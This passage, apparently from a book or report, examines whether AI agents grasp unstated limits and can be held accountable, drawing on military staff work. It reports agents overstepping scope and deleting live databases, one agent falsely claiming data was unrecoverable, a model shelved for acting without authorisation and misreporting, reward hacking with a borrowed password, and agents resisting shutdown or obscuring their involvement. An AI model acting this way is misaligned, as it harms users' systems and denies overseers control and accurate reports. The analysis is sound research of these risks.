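Local knowledge also tells people what a vague phrase refers to. Everyone at the firm may know which machine is "the old server", while the agent finds three that fit the description. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of gap with UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 system administration tasks such as deleting disused code branches, restarting a service and silencing an alert. Each task is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool.

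Each instruction has 32 versions, for 2,208 in all, and the rest of the task stays the same across them. The versions combine four degrees of clarity about the action with four degrees of precision about its target. Each combination has one version where a mistake would stay contained and one where it would spread through a shared or live system. A program compared the system before and after each run to see whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or done more than the task required.

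Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness, mostly with smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Depending on the combination, the agent overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The range in their abstract is higher, at 55.8% to 67.8%, because it excludes runs in which the agent stopped or asked instead of acting.

How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. Among runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% were correct and stayed within scope when the instruction named the target exactly. That fell to 8.6% when the instruction used a phrase that could refer to several objects, such as "the old one", and in 75.1% of those runs the agent changed something it shouldn't have.

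With the vaguest targets, an outsider could not have known the right answer. A person would also have been guessing, so the 8.6% reflects luck more than judgment. The agents were wrong to act at all. In the terms used for the bridge order, they overreached by treating missing information as something they could derive.

The models varied widely in how often they asked questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of its runs in one harness and 44.5% in another, while DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7%. A small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of its runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in a different one. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit option.

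Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread and nobody could undo it. This small difference counts against them more than their wrong guesses do, because the instruction showed what was at stake. A newcomer who doesn't know which server the manager means can still tell that guessing is worse when customers are using all of them. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent can put a question into words when the target is vague, but has no particular fact to ask about when the setting is dangerous. AM-Bench's low rate of questions about missing restrictions fits that explanation.

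They also cite a 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on the company's test environment when it deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted the car rental businesses that relied on them. Its instructions had not confined it to the test environment, presumably because whoever wrote them thought that limit was obvious.

The researchers caution that real operators have organisational context that helps them work out which object a request refers to, and that real systems often require a person to approve changes. Their figures therefore apply to an outsider working unsupervised, which is also the position of an agent moving a database while the manager is asleep.

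### Project instruction files

The simplest remedy is to write the local knowledge down where the agent will read it. Many software teams keep an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, in a project's main folder, and the harness gives it to the model at the start of each job. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one. A firm could record the month-end rule and the phone call to finance in such a file.

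Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They gave four agents 138 programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. Agents solved 2.4 percentage points more of the tasks with the developers' file than with no file, a difference that could be due to chance. Files written by a language model also made no significant difference to success, and they raised the cost of the work by more than 20% because agents explored and tested more.

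*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result in 288 runs of two agents on 17 tasks. Context files did not measurably change how often the code was correct. The agents failed because they designed or connected the code badly, and knowing more about the project would not have helped.

These results provide little evidence about unstated limits. Both experiments measured whether the code worked, and an agent can write working code after opening a file it should have left alone. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a language model rewrite every task as a detailed specification, because many of the original descriptions were too vague to test. This probably removed many of the gaps that an instruction file might have filled.

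Their more relevant finding is that agents generally followed the instructions in the files. In AM-Bench, compliance was 98.7% when the request stated the restrictions. Together, these results suggest that agents usually obey a written limit, at least when nothing else in the job conflicts with it. Researchers could test this directly by moving the restriction in the AM-Bench jobs from the request to a project file.

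Written rules can conflict, though. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a one-page rules file. One rule required a safeguard against processing the same request twice, and another required the agents to do exactly what the task specified. On these tasks the two rules clashed, which Dhuri had not planned. Three agents followed the task. The fourth added the safeguard, and the share of hidden tests it passed fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Dhuri wrote those tests to favour following the task, so someone with different priorities might have preferred the fourth agent's code. An employee would probably know which rule mattered more to the team, but the file didn't rank them.

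Dhuri also wanted to know whether the file would keep agents from crossing security boundaries. The agents rarely tried to cross them, with or without the file, and there were too few runs to tell whether it made a difference.

An instruction file can therefore hold limits that are stable, already noticed, and simple enough to fit into a sentence. Its writer will leave out anything they have forgotten is special knowledge, and the file goes out of date unless someone maintains it. If the month-end rule lapses but stays in the file, the agent will keep delaying work for no reason. It is worse if nobody adds a new rule, because a long and careful-looking file gives the agent even less reason to suspect that the rule is missing.

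### Memory and past records

Some harnesses give an agent a memory by saving notes from one job and supplying them in later ones. This suits local knowledge better in one respect, because nobody has to list everything in advance. If a manager says once that billing is off limits at month-end, the agent keeps a note. A firm could share the notes among all its agents, so that one correction reached them all by the next morning, which rarely happens with people.

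AM-Bench cannot show how much memory would help, since its runs took place in isolated containers, with memory switched off in one harness and earlier sessions cleared in another. One predictable weakness is that memory contains only what has come up before, so the agent may learn a limit by breaking it. That is tolerable when the limit concerns the format of a report, but not when it protects the only copy of a database. Firms have the same problem with new employees, so they start them on small jobs, which would make sense for agents too.

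An agent can also draw the wrong lesson from a correction. For example, the head of finance might insist on approving one change because the auditors are in the building. A colleague would know about the auditors, but an agent that didn't might note that finance must approve all changes, which would be wrong once the auditors left.

The organisation could also let the agent search its old messages, tickets and incident reports, which contain much local knowledge that never reaches a manual. Somebody probably complained by email the last time the old server failed to restart, and a list of past changes to the billing system would show a gap at the end of every month.

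The agent would then have to work out the rule from the documents. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), a benchmark of 104 everyday tasks, devotes a quarter of them to this ability. In one, the user names their current phone and asks for the cheapest way to buy a new one, and the agent has to infer the rules for trade-ins and contracts from an attached price document. The agent knows where to look because the user attached the document. A firm's archive, however, may hold a million messages, and the request to move a database gives the agent no reason to search them for the word "billing".

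The failures in Implicit Intelligence suggest that access alone would not be enough, since those agents could have checked the calendar or the settings in one step and often didn't. Dhuri cites an earlier study of software projects in which agents likewise rarely looked up a project's rules for contributors on their own. A harness could require a search before any change that is hard to undo, which would help with limits that are in the records.

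Records are least informative about what an organisation never does, because people write about their work and their accidents but seldom about actions nobody would consider. If the archive has no example of anyone copying customer data to a personal laptop, the agent can't tell whether the firm forbids it or nobody has ever needed to. Wider access also gives the agent new ways to overreach, because old messages contain passwords, salaries and complaints about colleagues. The firm may never have written down which of these the agent is allowed to read.

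## How expected consequences shape human judgment

Manuals, schooling and local knowledge help an executor know what the planner wants. Those who object to AI agents add that human executors make the effort to find out because they will suffer for getting it wrong. *Accountability* is the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or penalise it, and officers face a great deal of it. Psychologists have studied its effects for decades and found that it can worsen people's judgment as well as improve it.

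### What an officer faces

Suppose the battalion attacks the bridge without a plan for the demolition charges, and the defenders blow up the bridge. The mildest consequence is an after-action review, in which the unit discusses what it planned, what happened and why the two differed. Armies intend the review as training, not discipline, but few officers enjoy hearing their mistakes discussed in front of the people they command.

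Each officer's superior also writes regular evaluation reports, which promotion boards read. A senior commander who has lost confidence in the battalion commander can relieve him (remove him from the post) without accusing him of a crime. Poor work can also lead to formal proceedings. The Marine Corps legal guide *QUICKMAN June 2025 Update* (2025) covers officers' substandard performance as well as their misconduct.

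Prosecution is the most serious possible consequence. Under the United States Code's *Art. 92. Failure to obey order or regulation*, a court-martial can punish any member of the armed forces who "is derelict in the performance of his duties". According to the Department of Defense (2015), the prosecutor must prove that the accused had certain duties, knew or reasonably should have known about them, and failed in them wilfully, through neglect or through culpable inefficiency. A duty can come from an order, a standing procedure or the custom of the service, so an implied task can in principle be a legal duty.

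The Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains those elements, has gone through several editions since, and the Department of Defense's *Current Publications* page lists the 2024 edition as current. In *United States v. Blanks* (2018), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces held that negligence is still enough for a conviction. An appellant before the United States Court of Military Appeals (1993) had argued that simple negligence was an unfair standard for line officers' tactical decisions. His worry is understandable, because a decision made under fire can look careless to people who have time to study it.

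The law does protect people who try and fail. *United States v. Nelson* (2025), an unpublished opinion of the U.S. Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals that sets no precedent, quotes the manual's rule that a failure caused by ineptitude is not dereliction. The manual's example is a recruit who tries earnestly in rifle training but still can't shoot well enough to qualify. In *Nelson*, the court upheld the reprimand of a staff sergeant who inspected food facilities and had neglected her files and not properly completed five inspections.

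An officer who never thought about the charges might face a court-martial, but one who thought hard and wrongly concluded that there were none probably has a defence. Either could still receive a bad evaluation. Most bad inferences are more likely to damage the officer's career than to lead to a court-martial.

### Four functions of accountability

These sanctions serve four different functions.

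*Anticipation* is the care people take beforehand because they expect to answer for the result. For example, a battalion's operations officer rereads the order at two in the morning and notices the words "so that the brigade can cross". *Learning* is the correction that follows a mistake. After a review finds that nobody checked a bridge for explosive charges, somebody checks the next one.

*Selection* removes poor judges from posts where their judgment matters. A battalion may do better after the brigade commander replaces its commander, even if the old commander learned nothing and the new one isn't afraid. *Answerability* means someone has to explain what went wrong and make up for the loss, in this case by finding the brigade another way over the river.

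An organisation can have anticipation, selection or learning without having all three. Anticipation requires an executor who expects consequences and cares about them. Selection requires only that someone can identify people with poor judgment and replace them. Learning requires a truthful account of the mistake, which people give less readily if they may lose their job for it, so harsher selection can hinder learning.

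The US Army's evaluation system may have this weakness for a more mundane reason. Its rules require a superior to counsel each officer near the start of the rating period and then every quarter, and three people have to confirm the sessions on a form. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a study by two US Army War College professors, reports that the quarterly sessions hardly ever happen and that officers make up the dates, taking care that none falls on a weekend. The evaluation can still end a career, but officers miss the conversations that might have improved their judgment.

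### A simple model of the choice

Consequences can push an executor towards or away from a task. Suppose there is also a footbridge downstream that the brigade's order doesn't mention. The enemy could use it for a counterattack, so the brigade may well want it destroyed. But the brigade may be planning to send its own infantry across it, and nobody could rebuild it by 0600.

Let *p* be the probability that the planner wants the task done. Leaving out a wanted task costs *a*, doing an unwanted one costs *b*, and asking costs *k*, mostly in time. The expected losses are:

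- **acting:** (1 − *p*) × *b*
- **omitting:** *p* × *a*
- **asking:** *k*

Suppose *p* = 0.7, *a* = 10, *b* = 40 and *k* = 2. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 40 = 12 from acting, 0.7 × 10 = 7 from omitting, and 2 from asking, so the staff should ask. With these losses, asking is better than omitting whenever *p* is above *k*/*a*, or 0.2, and better than acting whenever *p* is below 1 − *k*/*b*, or 0.95. The staff should therefore act without asking only if it is at least 95% sure.

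That calculation uses the planner's losses. The executor decides according to the losses it feels, and these may be quite different.

| Situation | *p* | Acting | Omitting | Asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's losses, *k* = 2 | 0.7 | 12 | 7 | 2 | Ask |
| Executor bears a tenth of *b* | 0.7 | 1.2 | 7 | 2 | Act |
| Executor bears all of *b* but knows more | 0.97 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 2 | Act |
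| Planner's losses, *k* = 5 | 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 5 | Act |
| Planner punishes overreach tenfold | 0.9 | 40 | 9 | 5 | Ask |
| Planner makes questions cost 10 | 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 10 | Act |
| Planner does both | 0.9 | 40 | 9 | 10 | Omit |

In the second and third rows, both executors blow up the footbridge, so an observer who saw only the explosion could not tell them apart. Each feels an expected loss of 1.2. The well-informed executor made the right decision, but the other was reckless, because the planner's expected loss was 12 and asking a question would have meant a loss of 2.

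In the last four rows, the executor is 90% sure and should act. If the planner punishes overreach ten times as hard as the damage justifies, the executor asks instead, which raises the planner's expected loss from 4 to 5. If the planner only penalizes questions, perhaps by sneering at officers who ask them, the executor still acts. If the planner does both, the executor leaves the task undone, and the planner's expected loss is 9. In this example, a commander therefore does little harm by punishing overreach too harshly or by discouraging questions, unless he does both.

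Real staffs don't have these numbers, and the model assumes that the planner can answer a question correctly. The model still separates the two halves of the objection. Shared background changes *p*, because an officer who knows how brigades usually cross rivers is less often stuck at 0.7. Accountability changes the losses the executor feels, but a staff can't learn from a threat alone what the brigade plans to do with a footbridge.

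Accountability can still affect *p* indirectly if frightened people study the order for longer and notice something they would otherwise have missed. Experiments could test whether they do.

### Accountability to whom, and when

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) concluded that only some kinds of accountability improve judgment. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and how people reached their conclusions, and be entitled to ask for their reasons. In a legal task, people who expected to face such an audience did not give the usual extra weight to the evidence they read first.

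When people are accountable to an audience whose views they know, and have not yet committed themselves, they tend to shift towards those views, which saves effort. People who have already committed themselves put most of their effort into defending what they said. Tetlock said in an interview with Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences decisions but that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" of it make people more self-critical. A review by Hall (2015) likewise describes accountability as both weakening and strengthening biases.

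A battalion staff seldom works under the favourable conditions. It answers to a commander who writes its evaluations and whose opinions it knows well, so the research would predict that the staff will conform to those opinions.

Conformity may be reasonable in this kind of work, since the staff is trying to work out what its commander wants. If the brigade commander often talks about counterattacks, a staff that prepares for one has understood the commander correctly. Conformity becomes a fault when the commander has overlooked something. A staff that lists what the commander likes to hear about will overlook it too, and the list will look complete to the commander.

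Timing also matters, because a staff usually defends its task list after writing it, when people are inclined to justify what they have done. The harsh battalion commander in Barton's anecdote may therefore have got a problem statement that was easier to defend but not necessarily better.

Professional loyalties can have a similar effect. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated meeting about advertising copy with account managers, researchers and creative staff from real agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. Military staffs have comparable divisions. A supply officer who will one day need other supply officers' support may hesitate to suggest that the attack could be carried out with fewer trucks.

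### Judging the reasoning or the result

A commander can hold a staff to account for how it derived its tasks (*process accountability*) or for how the operation turned out (*outcome accountability*). Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. The usual explanation is that people who answer for results become anxious and stick to failing courses of action, while people who must explain their reasoning reflect on it. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock review this research in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* and warn that it has blind spots.

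Later experiments found limits to the benefits of process accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability gave better results than outcome accountability when people could weigh each cue separately, but not when they had to interpret the cues in combination. Deriving implied tasks often requires the second kind of judgment, since the staff has to read the verb in an order together with its purpose. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2023) found no effect, as stated in their title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*.

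In the largest experiment, which lasted ten months, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*) had 1,850 volunteers forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They randomly assigned the volunteers to be held accountable for their accuracy, for their reasoning, or for both equally. Everyone received the same training and learned how the questions turned out.

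The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

| Forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Reasoning | 0.330 |

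On a question with two possible answers, always assigning the right one a probability of 63% would score about 0.27, and always assigning it 59% would score about 0.34, so the difference between the top and bottom groups is real but modest. The difference grew over the ten months, which suggests that people held accountable for accuracy were freer to try new methods and keep the ones that worked.

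The comparison somewhat favours the accuracy group, because the researchers ranked everyone by the measure that only this group and the mixed group had been told to improve. Half of the reasoning group's score came from other forecasters' ratings of their explanations, and half came from activity, such as the number of forecasts they made and links they included. Forecasters could therefore raise their score by adding links without thinking any better.

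People who answered for their reasoning did, however, write explanations that were more useful to other forecasters, who became more accurate by reading them. In a headquarters, this could matter more than a small gain in accuracy, since other people have to act on the staff's conclusions.

Chang and colleagues also compared people held accountable for accuracy with people who were not held accountable and received no feedback. The second group scored much worse, at 0.411 against 0.282. But they had not been randomly matched with the main experiment's forecasters and, unlike the comparison group, had received no training. Training made no significant difference to accuracy in a separate comparison, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. The lack of feedback might explain it, in which case the benefit would come more from learning than from anticipating consequences.

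Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments, including the forecasting tournament, and found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. When they split the experiments by task difficulty, performance on simple tasks was 0.96 standard deviations higher under process accountability, while performance on complex tasks was 0.48 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability.

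The evidence for this rule is weak. Only three experiments counted as simple, and results varied greatly among both the simple and the complex ones. The two raters who decided which tasks were simple gave the lowest possible complexity rating to thinking up ideas for a new product. The article's table also shows one experiment with nobody in one of its two groups, and a computer simulation with the same two group sizes, 207 and 215, as the forecasting tournament. These may only be printing errors, but they make the article's precise figures harder to trust.

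Mission analysis has many interdependent parts, so under the rule, staffs should be judged by results. That is hard to do fairly because a battalion commander may seize only one defended bridge in a career, whereas the forecasters received an accuracy score about three times a month.

Suppose a careful commander keeps the bridge standing in 80% of attacks and a careless one in 60%, and an army chooses between them by the result of one attack each. The probability that they get the same result, which gives the army no basis for choosing, is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The probability that only the careless one saves the bridge, which leads the army to choose the wrong commander, is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Judging by results would also have passed Shattuck's three company commanders who made the right move after misreading their information.

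### Fear of error and false reports

In experiments on accountability, participants usually risk only a poor score or an awkward conversation. Evidence on how people judge when their careers are at stake has to come from organisations, and it is less clear-cut.

Wong and Gerras talked with scores of American officers, from captains in training to former brigade commanders. They began with the Army's mandatory training. A 2002 study had found that higher headquarters required company commanders to fit 297 days of it into 256 available days, so a commander who did nothing else would still have to leave out about one day in seven of the required training. In 2012 Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete everything they had to do before deploying.

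The reports nevertheless tended to show full compliance. A captain described squads of nine in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times, once under each squad member's name. Another unit gathered its platoons around the radio, told them "Don't touch girls", and recorded this as its quarterly training on sexual assault. When asked about such practices, officers usually first denied ever making a false report, then after about twenty minutes began talking about "fudging" and "massaging".

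The habit continued in combat zones. Units in Afghanistan and Iraq had to produce a set of slides about every contact with the enemy, and a senior officer said people stopped reporting contacts to avoid making the slides. Planners of the next operation would have wanted to know about those contacts.

These officers were doing something close to mission analysis. They had more tasks than time, so they decided which ones their superiors really cared about. Staffs do this every day, and the officers' decisions may often have been sensible. But they kept their decisions secret, so nobody could correct the bad ones. Some thought it was acceptable to lie by not reporting an accidental shot, while others, particularly in the combat arms, considered this a serious breach of discipline.

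The model can also include false reporting. Suppose an officer loses *m* by admitting that a task is undone, and loses *s* if a false report is detected, which happens with probability *q*. The officer does better by lying whenever *q* × *s* is less than *m*. If *q* is 5% and *s* is 50, the expected loss from lying is 2.5, so an officer who would lose 8 by telling the truth has a reason to lie. Punishing unfinished tasks more harshly raises *m* and makes lying more attractive.

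In the Army that Wong and Gerras describe, *q* was probably very low, because recipients knew the reports were unreliable and had often written similar ones themselves. *m* was high. One officer explained that a commander who truthfully reported 85% would look like a failure next to all the others who reported 100%. A false official statement is an offence under military law, but a severe penalty has little effect if almost nobody expects to face it.

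The study can't show how common false reporting is, because the officers were not a random sample and the monograph doesn't report how many admitted to each kind of falsehood. It also can't isolate fear as the cause. Some officers lied to get their soldiers leave or hot showers, and others because they thought the requirement was stupid. Impossible workloads would produce incomplete work even under a kind commander, though officers would be more likely to tell that commander about it.

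Fear did not distort every report. One officer said that people reported enemy sightings and casualties promptly and accurately because they knew what the reports were for. This suggests that telling an executor the purpose of a task makes them more honest about it, as well as improving the inferences they draw from it.

### When punishment helps

Punishment is most likely to improve an executor's inferences when he could have found the answer with more effort. If an order states its purpose but the operations officer didn't read that far, the prospect of a reprimand may make him read to the end next time. Punishing him for not knowing something he had no way to find out teaches him only that the job is risky. The legal distinction between neglect and ineptitude follows the same logic.

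The penalties for both kinds of error also have to bear some relation to the planner's losses. Organisations find this difficult because overreach is easier to see than omission. Everyone can see a footbridge blown up by mistake, but a useful task that nobody thought of goes unnoticed unless something goes wrong. A commander who punishes the errors he notices may therefore unintentionally punish overreach too much and omission too little, and his staff will learn to do only what the order states.

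Officers also have to expect honesty to leave them better off than concealment. Wong and Gerras recommend that senior leaders cut the number of requirements, check minor ones by sampling or auditing instead of demanding an officer's signature, and accept a report of 85% in some areas. In the model, these changes lower *m* and raise *q*. The expected consequences of asking questions matter in the same way, because an officer who fears looking ignorant will guess instead.

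Under these conditions the punishment need not be severe. The volunteers in the forecasting tournament had only their scores and rankings at stake, not their careers, yet those held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their reasoning. They did have to care about their scores and see them often enough to learn from them.

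## Whether AI agents can be held to account

Learning is the easiest of the four functions of accountability to reproduce in software. Developers give a language model far more scores in training than any volunteer in the forecasting tournament received, and the scores change its behaviour whether or not they matter to it. Developers can also carry out selection, by withholding or withdrawing a model. Researchers disagree about whether the prospect of a penalty can make an agent more careful, which is the anticipation function. Answerability mostly falls to companies, which sometimes answer late.

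### How training corrects a model

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert rubric. The grader can be a person, a program or another model, and its scores determine how software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers behind its output. A common form of the rule, applied to each attempt at a job, is:

**change in parameters = step size × (score − average score) × gradient**

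The gradient is the direction that would make the attempt more likely. If four attempts at moving a database score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the two successes more likely and the two failures less likely.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) counts this kind of correction among the purposes of sanctioning an AI agent. It works differently from a reprimand because a trained model has no record of the attempt that scored badly, only slightly different parameters. An officer remembers a reprimand, can work out what it was for, and expects another if he repeats the mistake. But the correction applies to every copy of the model, whereas a reprimand mainly teaches the officer who receives it.

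The model may also learn a narrower lesson than the developer intended. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares it to a puppy scolded for urinating indoors, which may learn not to urinate in the living room but still think the bedroom is allowed.

A more basic problem is that training corrects only what the grader detects. Arbel and colleagues describe a widely used method in which models practise on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematical proofs and code with tests. They think that extensive training of this kind makes models better at pursuing objectives and also inclined to pursue them. If the program checks only whether the database was transferred, an agent that used someone else's password to transfer it will still get full marks.

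Suppose an agent can move the database in two ways. The careful way succeeds 70% of the time, and a shortcut using a borrowed administrator password succeeds 90%. Finishing the job earns 1 point, and the grader subtracts a penalty whenever it detects overreach. The average scores might then be as follows.

| Grader | Careful way | Shortcut | Doing nothing | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
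| Rewards completion only | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | Shortcut |
| Subtracts 1, catches half of the shortcuts | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | Careful way |
| Subtracts 10, catches 1% of the shortcuts | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | Shortcut |
| Subtracts 10, catches half of the shortcuts, wrongly penalises 8% of careful runs | −0.1 | −4.1 | 0 | Doing nothing |

The third grader is ten times as harsh as the second but has less effect, because it misses nearly every shortcut. Armies have the same problem with false reports that nobody checks. The fourth grader teaches the agent to leave the job undone. Giving the grader written rules helps it judge the actions it detects, but it still has to detect the borrowed password.

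Once a firm is using the agent, there is usually no grader. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that developers do not systematically retrain models on the legal consequences of their actions in use. If the agent destroys the manager's only copy of the database, the model learns from this only if somebody reports the loss, the developer obtains a record of the run, and the next round of training includes that record. Until then, other customers' agents may make the same mistake.

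It can also be unclear which part needs correcting. Leibo and colleagues note that an agent may combine a base model from one company, further training by another and data from a third. If the agent deleted the database because the harness presented a test server and a live server under the same name, retraining the model would leave the confusing names in place.

### Withdrawing a model

For a developer, the nearest equivalent to relieving an officer is to withhold a model or withdraw it from use.

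In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, citing a Wall Street Journal article, that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back. In some tests it also did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

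Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. It therefore left fewer tasks unfinished but overreached more often. Jain said it was still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause, so it is too early to blame a grader that rewarded persistence and did not penalize unauthorized actions. The evidence also comes from the company's own tests, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says only that the model "occasionally" went ahead without permission. Still, OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model and did not, which suggests that it took the results seriously.

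Selection is in some ways easier with software. An army that judges two commanders by one attack each can easily promote the wrong one, but a developer can test two models on the same hundred jobs. If one model keeps the data safe in 80% of jobs like these and the other in 60%, the chance that the worse one scores higher is less than one in a thousand. This assumes that the test jobs resemble the real ones and that the results are independent.

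Rare errors are harder to catch. If a model destroys a database once in 10,000 jobs, a test of 100 jobs has only about a 1% chance of revealing the error, but customers who give the model a million jobs can expect it to destroy about 100 databases.

An evaluator also can't rely on the agent's own account of its work. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to freeze changes, then falsely claimed that the data was unrecoverable. Developers can compare what a model says with a log of its commands. A customer who doesn't have the log, or can't interpret it, may keep using an agent they should have replaced.

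OpenAI intends to keep refining the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra. This is a little like relieving an officer, retraining him and reappointing him. It may work well, but customers will need evidence beyond a new version number that the retrained model stays within scope.

### Whether a threat can make an agent careful

Arbel and colleagues believe that the law can influence agents directly, because agents already adapt to obstacles and drawbacks. An agent that can't use one software library looks for another, and one whose hardware is too slow moves the work elsewhere. A legal penalty is another drawback, so a competent agent should take it into account. For this to work, the penalty must get in the way of the agent's goals, and the agent must learn of it while working. The agent doesn't need to be conscious, to respect the law, or to have encountered that penalty in training.

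An interactive simulation tests whether real language models change their behaviour when changing legal incentives alter their expected payoffs, including in unfamiliar situations. This is a reasonable demonstration that models can respond to a penalty presented to them. But an agent moving a database has much else to attend to, and may not take the possibility of a lawsuit into account.

Blycha and colleagues, writing some months later, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They describe a loop in which a person knows the law, acts, bears the consequences and remembers them the next time. A parent helps complete the loop for a child, and directors and staff complete it for a company. For an AI agent the loop is incomplete, because the responsible person bears the consequences later, cannot supervise each act at the speed of the software, and has no quick way to pass the lesson back. Sanctions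 work on people through their bodies, assets and feelings, which an agent lacks in the usual sense. Blycha and colleagues conclude that a sanction after the event has "no demonstrated effect on the AI agent's next act".

Blycha and colleagues argue for this claim but don't test it. A footnote also leaves open whether an AI system could behave as if it had feelings, enough to change its conduct at the prospect of enforcement. The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. Arbel and colleagues discuss a penalty that the agent knows about before it acts, while Blycha and colleagues discuss one imposed afterwards. If a regulator fines the manager's firm in March, an agent that starts work in April won't even know about the fine unless somebody mentions it in the request.

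The agent must also have a goal that the penalty would set back. If its only goal is to finish moving the database tonight, a fine next month won't deter it. If training has disposed it to protect the user's interests, it may try to avoid the fine because the user would have to pay. But its caution would then come mostly from training, and the manager could probably get the same caution by explaining how much a mistake would cost.

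A stated penalty also informs the agent of a restriction. Suppose a manager writes, "You will be shut down if you touch the billing system this week", and the agent leaves billing alone. The threat may have deterred it, or it may only have needed to learn of the limit. Agents in AM-Bench nearly always obeyed restrictions stated in the request, without any threat.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by stating the same restriction in every run and varying only the penalty and the chance of detection. If deterrence works, overreach should fall as the expected penalty rises. The researchers should also count omissions, questions and false reports, since an agent that gives up or hides its mistakes would otherwise look well behaved. Some runs could penalize the user instead of the agent, to show whose losses the agent takes into account.

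The experiment by Ji and colleagues provides some related evidence on whether agents weigh consequences at all. Agents went ahead almost as often when a mistake could spread through a live system as when it would stay contained. The consequences were harm to others, not penalties for the agent, but an agent that overlooks the danger to a live database may also overlook a clause about damages.

If threats do work on agents, they may encourage misconduct as well as care, just as incentives led some officers to falsify training reports. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect agents facing liability to try to obscure who was involved, as people do. They also explain that agents may resist being shut down because an agent can't achieve its goal once it is off. Making shutdown the penalty for overreach could therefore give a capable agent a reason to interfere with the people checking for it.

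### Which agent did it

The law can only punish an agent it can identify. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and works with a group of small open-source agents and a mapping service. Three months later the FBI calls, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The log lists an assistant that nobody recognises, and the small agents no longer exist.

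Investigators have to connect the intrusion to a person or company, a link Arbel and colleagues call *thin* identity. Punishing the software itself requires *thick* identity, which means knowing which copies and helpers share a set of goals. Otherwise the penalty may fall on something that will never act again, or on something that had no part in the decision. They compare this to identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty.

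An officer can't easily escape his record by taking on a new identity. Leibo and colleagues call this kind of difficulty "identity friction", and software has very little of it. A sanctioned AI agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as some company owners close an indebted firm and open a similar one under a new name.

They describe two ways of restoring the friction. One is to register each agent under a permanent identifier, linked to its human operator if it has one, and revoke the registration if the agent causes serious harm. Any system that deals with agents would refuse unregistered ones. The other is to register an agent, and so let it operate, only if another party agrees to supervise it. Its misconduct would count against the supervisor and against later agents from the same source. Agents would then have a superior with a reason to watch them, which is something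 like the place in a rank structure that Freestone thinks they cannot have.

### Money attached to an agent

Leibo and colleagues also suggest a "digital peculium", which would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. The term comes from Roman law, which let a slave owner set aside a fund, the *peculium*, that an enslaved person could use to do business on the owner's behalf. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund.

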